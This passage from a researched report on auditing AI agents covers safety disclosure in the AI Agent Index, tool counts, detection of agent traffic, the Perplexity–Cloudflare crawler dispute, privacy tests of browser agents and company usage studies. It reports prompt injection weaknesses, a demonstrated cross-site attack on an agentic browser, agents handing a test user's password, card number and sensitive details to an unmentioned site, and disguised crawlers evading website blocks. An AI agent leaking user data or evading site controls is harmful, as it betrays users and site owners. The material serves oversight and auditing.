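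The width of this range depends only on the proportion of agents whose developers said nothing, which here is 83%. A margin of error would shrink with a larger sample, but this range would be the same for an index of 300 agents if the developers of 250 said nothing.

Any single figure within the range depends on an assumption about the silent companies. Treating silence as "no test" gives 17%. Assuming that the silent companies resemble those that published results, another common way of handling missing data, gives 100%, because every developer that published results had evidently run a test. Neither assumption is satisfactory. Companies with good results have a reason to publish them, so the silent companies probably differ from those that published, but some may have run tests and withheld the results for legal, commercial or security reasons.

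Better answers from companies would narrow the range. If the developers of ten agents with empty fields showed an auditor credible evidence of testing, the lower limit would rise from 17% to 50%. If the developers of four others confirmed that they had done no testing, the upper limit would fall to 87%. An index's distinction between "None" and "None found" therefore matters, and receiving substantive comments on only four agents limited how far the range could be narrowed. An auditor cannot tell from an empty field whether the developer tested that particular agent.

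The narrower claim that 25 developers' products have no *published* results depends only on how thorough the search was, not on any assumption about what happened inside the companies. The second annotator, the automated search and the email to companies make it less likely that the team missed a document, but they can't rule it out.

### What documents can settle

An auditor can use public documents to prove that a company made a commitment, whether or not the company keeps it. These documents include safety frameworks and usage policies, such as a policy that forbids passing an agent off as a human. An archived copy also records the wording on a given date, so an auditor can detect later changes.

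Public documents are good evidence of a product's stated defaults. According to its entry in the Index, Claude Code is read-only by default and asks for explicit approval before it edits files or executes commands. The entry also describes an auto-approve mode, in which the agent can take many steps without asking. An auditor can therefore say what a new user should expect, but not which mode a particular programmer was using at a given time.

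An auditor can sometimes refute a claim by comparing public documents, without seeing any logs. Suppose a sales page says that a person approves everything an agent does, while the help pages explain how to run it in the background without approval. The sales page then describes the product incorrectly, though the auditor still doesn't know whether any customer has used the background mode.

A documentation audit can also establish that a company has published nothing on a subject, provided the search is thorough enough. Such a gap can be revealing when the company has published on related subjects. Perplexity, for example, has published research on defending against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read. Yet Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Comet works at the highest level of autonomy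 in the Index, and security researchers found several prompt injection weaknesses in it during 2025.

Auditors cannot tell from public documentation whether a control is switched on in a given deployment or how often it fails. IBM's statement that guardrails are enforced automatically could be true whether they stop 99% of attacks or 60%. To find the rate, someone has to attack the agent or examine records of attacks on it.

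### A platform and its operator: HubSpot Breeze

The limits are clearest when different companies control different parts of an agent. HubSpot, which makes sales and customer service software, offers a platform called Breeze where businesses create agents by filling in templates. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the platform that connects it to tools, and the customer operates the agent.

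In their case study, Staufer and colleagues report that Breeze requires approval for actions by default. The operator can change this during setup, and an agent that starts automatically, for example when someone's data changes, can run in the background without approval. On a scale of autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user can only observe, they rate Breeze at L1 to L3 while a customer is designing an agent and at L5 once automatic triggers are running it. For platforms, the Index describes the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, so the L5 rating reflects the autonomy Breeze makes possible, and a typical customer's agent may have much less.

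HubSpot's documentation can't show whether a particular customer has kept the approval step on. The customer's public statements are weak evidence about the model, since the customer cannot inspect it. Staufer and colleagues describe the agent as a joint product in which neither side fully controls or sees what the other contributes.

OpenAI builds ChatGPT Agent's model and harness and hosts the virtual computer on which the agent works, so a single system card can cover most of what determines the agent's behaviour. HubSpot could not write a document that did the same for every agent its customers build.

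HubSpot's public documentation mainly covers compliance and data security, which Staufer and colleagues found to be typical of enterprise platforms. Its trust page lists three outside frameworks as security controls for its customer-service and sales agents. One is the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and the other two are from OWASP, a software security non-profit. From this list, a buyer can learn that HubSpot says it works with these frameworks, but not how a customer's agent would respond to a hostile email.

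Staufer and colleagues also report that a security firm, PacketLabs, carried out penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) on Breeze, but that HubSpot provides neither the method nor the results. This is direct evidence that a lack of published results does not imply a lack of testing. *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, a page by another security company, Adversa AI, reports that the PacketLabs test found HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection. The page is a vendor's risk rating, which is weaker evidence than the test report would be. If the page is right, though, a fact that would matter a great deal to a buyer was available somewhere but was missing from the Index.

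### Do such indexes reward paperwork?

Almost any relevant text fills a field in the AI Agent Index, so a company could improve its entry by writing more about its agent without making the agent any safer. The filled fields contain 14 words on average, and in the chart of all 1,350 fields, Staufer and colleagues count an entry of one to ten words as "brief" rather than missing.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on what they disclose about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which agents and other products run. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores depend largely on the effort companies put in. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called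 the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies share an incentive to avoid a low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

Company size probably matters as well. The fullest safety reporting on agents came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, which can afford specialist staff. Staufer told Free Malaysia Today (*Crucial safety info missing on AI 'agents'*, 2026) that evaluations need to fit the context in which an agent is used, and that this is very hard and not currently done outside the very big AI companies. A start-up's thin entry may therefore mean that it has too few people to write documentation or that it has run too few tests to report, and readers can't tell which from the Index.

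The best reply to the objection is that non-disclosure is itself a finding. A hospital or bank choosing an agent can't take account of tests that the developer keeps secret, however good they are. The lack of disclosure for 25 of the 30 products also shows regulators that voluntary reporting has not made this evidence public. Both points hold even if all 25 agents are safe. Staufer and colleagues conclude that structured reporting requirements may be needed.

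But the reply supports only conclusions about disclosure. Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had it in only one. A buyer can therefore check far more about Claude Code, but this doesn't show that Claude Code misbehaves less often. A procurement team that used the number of filled fields as a safety score would be making the mistake that critics of such indexes worry about. Staufer and colleagues also warn that others could cite their work selectively to legitimise inadequate safety measures.

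An index can make empty paperwork less rewarding by asking for details that are hard to provide without doing the work, such as the test procedure, the failure rate and the tester's name. The rule that a model's test results don't automatically count for an agent also helps. Under a looser rule, any product that used a well-documented model could have received credit for the model provider's results. Staufer told the University of Cambridge that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model.

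### Languages, dates and comparisons over time

The Index covers documentation in English and Mandarin, so it may understate what companies publish in other languages. Two native speakers helped check the documentation from Chinese companies. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only one had a documented safety framework and only one had documented compliance with standards, but Staufer and colleagues caution that the others may comply without saying so publicly.

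All entries describe products as they were on 31 December 2025, and products have changed since. For instance, Rework's *Before You Turn on HubSpot's Breeze Agents* (2026) reports that HubSpot's March 2026 release added controls for approving an agent's use of tools in its customer database. After that month, the Index's account of approvals in Breeze could have misled anyone who relied on it, even if the account was accurate when written. The team accepts corrections through its website, but the AI Agent Index still presented the 2025 edition as its latest in June 2026, and no newer one appears to have followed.

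The first edition of the AI Agent Index, which describes agents as of 31 December 2024, is a poor baseline for judging whether disclosure is improving. According to its *Further Details*, it covered 67 systems, including robots and research agents, under looser criteria. The 2025 edition kept only nine fields unaltered, derived 16 from older ones, added 16 and deleted eight. The response rate also fell, which Staufer and colleagues attribute to the first edition's inclusion of academic groups, which had replied more often. Both editions found little public information about safety, but a change in the percentage of empty fields could come from the new questions or the new selection of agents as easily as from the companies' conduct.

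The Foundation Model Transparency Index has run for longer, and its December 2025 edition appears to be the most recent. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40.69 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this as a reversal of earlier progress. As with the agents, the average can also change when researchers score different companies or ask different questions, so the scores of individual companies are a useful check. AI21 Labs, for example, went from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, while the average hardly changed.

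## What outsiders can measure without the company's records

Auditors can gather evidence beyond a developer's own account of its agent without the company's cooperation. Anyone can count the tools that programmers publish for agents, record the requests that agents send to a website, or sign up for a product and test it.

### Counting the tools built for agents

An agent acts through its tools, so a catalogue of tools gives an idea of what agents could do. Many tools now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024 for connecting agents to outside data and software. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools through this standard. For example, a server for a mail service might offer one tool to search a mailbox and another to send a message. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents in their index support MCP.

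In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) searched GitHub and Smithery, an MCP server registry, for public MCP servers and found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects with no GitHub stars, then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to discard documentation and unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

The same model sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read or fetch data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time. At that level of agreement, a gap of a few percentage points between categories would mean little.

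To estimate use, Stein took monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, the public libraries from which programmers install JavaScript and Python software. These counts were available for 3,854 of the servers, which offer 42,498 tools. Action tools accounted for 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Among published tools, however, only 36% are action tools, and about half are perception tools, which read data.

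However, a download shows only that someone installed a server, not that an agent called it. A programmer may install a server once and have an agent call it 10,000 times. A company that sets up a fresh virtual machine every night may download the same server 365 times a year and never call it.

Stein's percentages also count each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a browser server has 20 tools for clicking, typing and other actions, and five for reading pages. Each installation adds 20 uses to the action total and five to the perception total, even if the agent only reads. The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore good evidence that the tools people install increasingly allow agents to act, but much weaker evidence that agents act more often. Measuring how often agents act requires records of the tool calls, which model providers hold.

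For servers created before October 2025, Stein read the list of tools once, on 1 October 2025. Stein therefore counts a server that added action tools that summer as having had them from the start, which could make the early share of action tools too high and the reported rise too small.

Public registries also leave out tools that firms write for their own agents, servers that run remotely, and the ready-made connectors in products such as Claude's chat application. A bank, for example, has good reasons to keep private a tool that lets an agent move money. Stein warns that the download data may mostly show what developers are trying out, not what companies run every day. Smithery's usage counts, which include remote servers, allow a partial check. Software and IT tools made up 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads from NPM and PyPI, so the download figures seem to overstate the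 share of these tools somewhat.

Counting tools works best as an early warning. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their products. The number of public servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This increase gives a financial regulator a reason to start asking banks and payment firms about payments by agents, though it doesn't show that agents are making many of them. Stein developed the monitor as part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England.

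Tool counts may not stay useful for long. A tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent could use a browser tool to read the news or to empty a bank account, and download data would not show which. Stein expects tool counts to become less informative as general-purpose tools spread, and to stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them.

### How a website can recognise an agent

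When an agent uses a browser, the websites it visits can log its requests. These logs provide a record of what the agent did there, separate from the company's, but an auditor can use them only if the site can tell which visitors were agents and whose they were. A visitor can identify itself in several ways.

| Signal | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The visitor's software sends a line of text with its name, such as "Chrome" or "Perplexity-User" | The sender can write anything |
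| Published address range | The company lists the internet addresses its agents connect from, and the site compares | Doesn't cover agents that run on a user's own computer |
| Signed request | The agent signs part of each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public key | Works only for companies that choose to sign |

Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard for signed requests, is voluntary, like the other two signals. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the company's secret key, but a missing one shows very little, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either.

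Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of only 7 of the 30 agents published stable user-agent strings and address ranges. Six agents used strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits resembled a person's. Only one of the 30, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. The developers of 16 agents did not clearly state how their agent behaves towards websites, for example whether it follows a site's rules for automated visitors. These counts come from documentation, not from traffic, and more companies may have started signing requests since the end of 2025.

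A site can also try to recognise agents that don't identify themselves. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded each visitor's browser settings and how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. They ran seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, 1,000 times each on tasks such as booking a flight or posting in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers. Several agents share the same browser settings, so settings alone often failed to tell them apart, but their behaviour differed. Some pasted text into a form all at once, where a person would type it. A classifier trained on these data detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare, which many websites pay to filter their traffic, detected one.

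Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, reached a similar result without studying behaviour. Between January and May 2026, they had six agents visit test sites. They could distinguish all six from people and from each other by combining details of the network connection, the request and the browser. Attempts to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot.

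Both teams chose the agents and knew in advance which visits came from them. On an ordinary website, most visitors are people and some agents are unfamiliar. Suppose agents make 1% of the visits to an online shop, and a detector catches every one of them but also flags 1% of human visits. Out of 100,000 visits, it flags all 1,000 by agents and 990 by people, so an auditor who treated every flagged visit as an agent's would be wrong about half the time. Students at one university also don't represent everyone who uses the web. A person whose password manager fills in forms, for example, might look somewhat like an agent. Wang and colleagues add that future agents may behave more like people.

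### Perplexity and Cloudflare

A dispute from August 2025 shows how hard it can be to attribute traffic to a company. Perplexity runs an AI search service that fetches web pages to answer questions. According to Staufer and colleagues, Perplexity publishes user-agent strings for two visitors, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. It also argues that an assistant that fetches a page for a user works "just like a human assistant" and need not follow robots.txt, a file in which a website states which automated visitors may read which pages. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary.

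Some of Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they had barred both of its declared bots. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's test in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. They bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, added a robots.txt file that barred all bots, and blocked Perplexity's declared bots at the firewall. When they then asked Perplexity about the sites, it answered with details of their content.

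Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from what appeared to be an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, at addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Across tens of thousands of domains, Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to this undeclared crawler, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared one. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped. It also stopped when Cloudflare removed the ban from the file and showed it a block page instead. Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots.

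A Perplexity spokesperson called the post a "sales pitch", said the screenshots showed that no content had been accessed, and denied that the bot was Perplexity's, according to CyberScoop's *AI company Perplexity is sneaking to get around blocks on crawlers*. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* covers a later, fuller reply, in which Perplexity said that Cloudflare had mistaken unrelated traffic from Browserbase, a company that provides cloud browsers, for Perplexity's. Perplexity said it used Browserbase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, and that it fetched pages because users had asked about them.

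The test on the new domains is fairly strong evidence for the narrow claim that Perplexity's service obtained pages whose owner had barred it. Hardly anyone else had a reason to visit those sites, so a disguised browser that visited when Cloudflare asked Perplexity about them was probably fetching pages for Perplexity, whether Perplexity or a supplier ran it. Perplexity's reply is compatible with this, since the company admits that some requests went through Browserbase. The result for ChatGPT also makes it less likely that the test would have flagged every AI search service regardless of its behavior.

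The evidence for millions of requests a day is weaker. Cloudflare got that figure by using machine learning and network signals to recognise the same visitor on sites it hadn't asked Perplexity about, and it didn't publish the details. If other Browserbase customers' visits look the same, Cloudflare may have counted them as Perplexity's. The 45,000 requests that Perplexity acknowledges would be at most 1.5% of Cloudflare's figure, and outsiders can't verify either number. If the traffic did come through Browserbase, its records of which customer started each browser could show how much was Perplexity's. Both sides had money at stake: Cloudflare sells bot blocking, and Perplexity's product depends on reading other people's websites.

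Even if the two companies agreed on the origin of every request, they would still disagree about whether robots.txt should apply when a user has asked for a page, and no measurement could settle that. The test covered Perplexity's search service and not its browser agent, Comet, though Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Corral and colleagues expected the behaviour they had seen to change as soon as they published.

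### Testing live products

A website's log covers only what an agent does on that site. An auditor can find out how an agent handles its own user's information by using the agent themselves. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested eight products this way in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, taking 15 measurements of each. They excluded privacy concerns that a person using the underlying browser directly would also have faced.

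To test the agents' decisions, the researchers built a small shoe-shopping site, gave each agent the address of the front page, and told it to find the cheapest shoes. The front page linked to two product pages on other domains. The sneaker page was ordinary and served as a control. The dress-shoe page contained the feature being tested, such as a cookie banner or a form asking for an email address. The user had never mentioned the dress-shoe page, so the agent had no reason to assume the user trusted it.

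To test how agents handled personal information, Ukani and colleagues invented a user called Sarah, with an email address, a postcode and a password. They gave the agents these details in several ways, including in an earlier chat message. One version of the dress-shoe page showed the price and offered a discount in return for personal details. Another hid the price until the visitor entered those details. Because the researchers ran the site, they could see what an agent submitted without relying on its log or report.

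They found 30 concerns, between two and seven for each agent. Four agents accepted all cookies in at least one of three tests, although the banner made it just as easy to refuse. Three agents passed on details from the earlier chat:

- Claude for Chrome gave Sarah's age and postcode, and only when the page hid the price.
- Claude Computer Use gave her email address, login details, race and sexual orientation, among other things, even when the price was already visible.
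- Director, a Browserbase product, gave all of this and her credit card number.

Agents that kept her details private mostly typed in a made-up value or reported that they couldn't see the price.

The total of 30 concerns is less informative than the individual results. Seven of the concerns are only that the agent has to send its data to a model on someone else's servers, which is a fact about the product's design, not its behaviour. A disclosed password also counts the same as an accepted cookie banner in the total.

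Ukani and colleagues found only two privacy concerns with Comet, one of them about the location of its model, and found that it blocked more trackers than an ordinary browser. A product can therefore do well in a hands-on privacy test even when, as with Comet, Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation. The result doesn't show that Comet is safe in other respects, such as resistance to prompt injection, which the study did not test.

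Browsers normally prevent one website from reading what another shows the user. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined whether an agent could be tricked into carrying information across that boundary. They tested seven products by hand in January and February 2026, using their own accounts. They demonstrated a complete attack on one, ChatGPT Atlas. In three others, they found that an attack would be possible if a prompt injection succeeded, but they did not show one succeeding. An auditor should report a demonstrated attack and a possible one as different findings. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a full prompt injection attack.

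Auditors can also record the traffic a product sends from their own computer. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) applied this method to AI assistants that run as Chrome extensions and can't operate the browser themselves. According to a summary by Ukani and colleagues, the extensions sent the content of web pages to their makers' servers, and some passed users' prompts to outside trackers. The method is less useful for an agent like ChatGPT Agent, whose browser runs in the company's cloud, because the browser's traffic never passes through the auditor's machine.

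### The limits of a test account

Hands-on audits usually involve a few accounts and a small number of runs, and agents don't behave the same way every time. In one run, ChatGPT Agent worked out the user's postcode from an internet address and sent it to the test page. A single run like this shows that the agent can do this, but not how often it does. A clean result is harder to interpret, because an agent that disclosed an email address in a quarter of all runs would still have about a 6% chance of not disclosing it in any of ten independent runs. Results may also depend on the account, because a business customer's settings can differ from those of a researcher with a personal subscription.

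Products also change during an audit. On 19 September 2025, Ukani and colleagues found that Director ran on a Chromium browser 16 major versions out of date. They reported this in October and Browserbase dismissed the report, but by 13 November Director had a current version. Perplexity fixed a missing warning about dangerous websites before the paper came out. Of the 13 problems the researchers reported to companies, this was the only one listed as patched, while five had been dismissed. An audit should therefore give the date of every test and the product's version number if it has one, as this one did. A reader in late 2026 can't assume that any of these eight agents still behaves as it did when it was tested.

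Finally, a test account doesn't show typical use. Ukani and colleagues designed their pages to draw private information out of an agent, including details such as sexual orientation that most shoe shops don't ask for. Real users may have months of saved conversations that an agent could draw on, or they may never have told it anything private. The audit shows that Director gave Sarah's password to a website she had never mentioned, but finding out how many real users this has happened to would require Browserbase's records.

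## Usage data held by agent and model companies

Like Browserbase, each company that runs an agent or the model behind it is the only one that can search its own records. Some of these companies analyse their own traffic and publish the results. Their studies cover millions of real tasks, far more than an outsider with test accounts could observe, but readers see only the totals the companies release. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most useful of these studies for an auditor because it covers how closely people supervise their agents.

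### From private traffic to a published figure

Part of the study covers Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to its models. This traffic can include source code, business email and medical records. Privacy rules prevent Anthropic's researchers from inspecting it by hand, so they use software to analyze it.

The process starts with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reads each call with the operator's instructions and the conversation up to that point. It then labels the industry, the complexity of the goal, any safeguards, whether a person seems to be involved, and whether the action can be undone. It also scores risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. For each question, it can answer "not inferable" or "other".

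Next, the system groups similar calls into clusters, gives each cluster a short description and averages its scores. A cluster of agents that send meeting reminders, for example, scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. The system discards any cluster with too few different calls or too few customers, because a description of what one firm's agent does might identify the firm. Anthropic publishes the percentages, averages and descriptions that remain, but no transcripts.

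These protections remove some of what an auditor would most like to see. Anthropic acknowledges that a task performed by only a few customers will not appear among the clusters. If the minimum were 20 customers, a dangerous use by 19 companies would be missing even if their agents had made 100,000 calls. Averages can also hide rare events. If 95 of a cluster's 100 calls score 1 for risk and the other five score 10, the average is 1.45, which looks almost harmless.

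The scores are rough. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level and relied on Claude's general judgement, so that it could consider risks nobody had listed in advance. A cluster with a risk score of 6 is probably riskier than one with a score of 3, but not necessarily twice as risky.

### Isolated calls and whole sessions

The API sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link their requests into sessions, because the customers run their own harnesses. For example, an agent might look up a client, draft a letter and email it. If the sample includes the email call, Claude can read the steps that led to it, but the study can't show what the agent did next or how many calls the whole task took.

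Anthropic makes the Claude Code harness and runs the model, so it can follow a session from beginning to end. However, Claude Code is one product, and people overwhelmingly use it for software development. The figures below also cover only interactive sessions. They exclude runs that a script starts with nobody at the keyboard, where supervision is probably lightest.

Anthropic used data on whole sessions to measure how long Claude works before it stops, whether because it has finished, has a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls each such stretch a turn. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and changed little over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has declined somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be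 because the user base, which doubled between January and mid-February, became larger and more varied, and because users returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. Faster models and agents working in parallel finish the same work in less time, so autonomy could increase while turns get shorter. The rise to 45 minutes is also at the 99.9th percentile, which describes very unusual use. Quoting that figure alone would give a poor idea of the product, because the typical turn lasts less than a minute.

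Session data also show whether Claude or the user stops the work. On the most complex tasks, Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In 35% of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

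### The documented default and what users do

The AI Agent Index recorded that Claude Code asks for approval by default. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. An auditor relying on documentation would have described the default correctly but could not have known how often users switched it off, because they do so on their own machines.

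The measured rate contradicts any claim that a person approves everything Claude Code does. It is fairly credible, since a company has little reason to exaggerate how often customers turn off a safeguard. But neither the rate nor the documentation shows which setting a particular programmer was using.

Anthropic interprets the rise in auto-approval from 20% to 40% as trust that builds with experience, but it could also reflect differences between heavy and light users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. If these heavy users preferred auto-approval from their first week, the rate would rise with the number of sessions even if nobody changed their habits. Following the same people over time would distinguish between the two explanations.

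Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when needed. The reasons for the interruptions support this only in part. In a sample of 500,000, Claude judged that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they inform or correct Claude in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic adds that these users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

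In a post on Claude Code's permission modes, Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of requests for manual approval. They may not be examining what they approve, but a careful reviewer would also accept 93% if 93% of the proposed actions were fine. To judge the quality of the review, an auditor would need to know how often users accepted actions they should have refused.

### Counting calls, deployments or people

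Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in the API sample. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times counts far more than one that answers a question with a single search. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of agents built on Claude that write software.

A hypothetical provider with 100 deployments shows how large the difference can be.

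| Type | Deployments | Calls each | Total calls | Share of deployments | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 910 | 9,100 | 10% | 91% |
| Other | 90 | 10 | 900 | 90% | 9% |

Coding's share of calls and its share of deployments are both correct. The provider would need the share of calls to plan its computing capacity, while a regulator who wants to know which industries use agents would need the share of deployments. Anthropic states that its sample reflects the volume of activity, not the distribution of deployments, but people who quote the study may leave this out.

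*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to compare the use of ChatGPT with that of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. Codex's share of usage was much larger when measured by output tokens, the small units of text that models generate, than by number of users. Among people with personal accounts who had used either product in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% had used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the group's output tokens. Among users with business accounts, 17.3% had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens.

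Whether calls or sessions are counted matters most for rare and serious actions. Claude judged 0.8% of the sampled API calls, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent looks up 124 records and then sends one email based on them, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every session ends with an irreversible action. The published figure is compatible with this pattern and with one in which most sessions contain no irreversible action. Anthropic can't tell which is closer to the truth because it can't link API calls into sessions.

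### What the classifier gets wrong and what it can't see

According to Anthropic, 73% of the API calls appear to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% come from agents that seem to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. The sample is so large that, if the calls were independent, the sampling margin of error on the 73% would be only about a tenth of a percentage point. Mistakes by the classifier could cause a much larger error.

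In a manual check, Anthropic found that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but sometimes found involvement where there was none. Text written by people can cause this mistake, for example when an agent moderates forum posts by people who aren't supervising it.

Take a hypothetical classifier that catches every case of real involvement but also reports involvement in 20% of the calls that have none. If the true share is *p*, the classifier will report *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.73 gives

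*p* = (0.73 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.66.

If the classifier wrongly found human involvement in 20% of the calls that had none, and reported involvement in 730 of 1,000 calls, about 662 would really have it and the other 68 would be errors. The 20% rate is invented. For the same reported figure, the true share would be 70% at an error rate of 10%, and 55% at a rate of 40%.

Such errors also affect comparisons between groups. Anthropic reports human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If the classifier wrongly found human involvement in 20% of the calls that had none, in both groups, the true figures would be about 84% and 59%, and the gap would be wider than reported. If it made this mistake mostly on simple tasks, the gap would be narrower than reported. Correcting the comparison therefore requires an error rate for each group, not just an overall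 rate.

Because of this error, Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound. The bound applies only to involvement that the model provider can see. For example, an agent might draft replies to customers through the API, and an employee might read each one before it goes out. The API traffic would contain no sign of the employee. If the true visible share were 66%, and people later reviewed half of the remaining actions, the full share would be 83%. The first error makes the estimate too high and the second makes it too low, and the published data are not enough to tell which is larger.

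Test traffic also makes usage data harder to interpret. One of the riskiest clusters involved hiding code that steals access keys inside what looked like ordinary software features. Anthropic believes many of these calls were security evaluations, in which someone deliberately gives a model a harmful task. If tests are common, real use is less risky than the clusters suggest. Tests would also make human supervision of real agents look rarer than it is, because automated tests usually have nobody approving each step. Customers could help by marking their test traffic. Anthropic also can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades that Claude ordered took place, but an exchange's records would show this.

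In a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic checked a model's labels against telemetry that the product records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or changing code showed added or deleted lines. This is a better check than asking a second model, which might make the same mistakes. But API traffic contains no equivalent automatic record of whether a person was supervising, so labels about supervision can't be checked this way.

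### Perplexity, OpenRouter, Microsoft and OpenAI

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack et al., 2025) examines what people asked Perplexity's Comet to do between July and October 2025. Yang works at Harvard and the other five authors work at Perplexity. They counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in an outside application such as email, which excluded plain web searches. They analysed all the agentic queries from a random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent.

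Software grouped a sample of queries by meaning and summarised each group. The researchers then merged, split and trimmed the groups by hand to create the final categories, and a classifier sorted the queries into them. The classifier received a reworded description of what the user wanted and some context, such as the website, but never the user's own words. Its labels matched those in a checked set of 1,000 queries 89% of the time for broad topics and 81% for specific tasks.

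Productivity accounted for 36% of agentic queries and learning for 21%. By context, 55% of queries were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. However, Yang and colleagues excluded enterprise and government customers and people who had opted out of letting Perplexity keep their data for training. The professional share across all Comet users is therefore probably higher than 30%. The categories also describe what people wanted Comet to do, so a query labelled as a purchase may not have resulted in one.

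OpenRouter passes requests from developers and users to hundreds of models from different companies, so its data cover many providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic without access to the text, using only metadata such as the time, the model, the number of tokens and whether the request ended in a tool call. To determine what requests were about, the study relied on labels that OpenRouter had produced for about 0.25% of prompts, from users who agreed to share data in return for a discount. The classifier that assigned these labels processed at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. Coding requests routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, so it would often have processed only their opening instructions.

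They report that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year, although consistent labels were available only from May. They sometimes incorrectly describe this as a share of requests. They also report that programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. If programming requests are 3.5 times as long as the rest, just 22% of requests would account for half of all tokens.

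The mix of uses also depends heavily on the models included. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay was the largest category on OpenRouter for open-weight models (those anyone can download) from Chinese developers, at about a third of tokens. One could not infer this from Anthropic's API data. Stein notes that studies of agent use focus on US-based platforms, with little evidence from Chinese ones.

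The largest study of coding agents is *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026). It examined 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions by 3.2 million users, all from US regions in the first week of June 2026. A session is a whole conversation, which can contain many turns. The telemetry recorded the time and length of each model call and tool call, the names of the model and tool, and whether the call succeeded, but no prompts, code or tool arguments. An auditor with this data could learn that an agent ran a terminal command and that the command failed, but not whether it was meant to list files or delete them.

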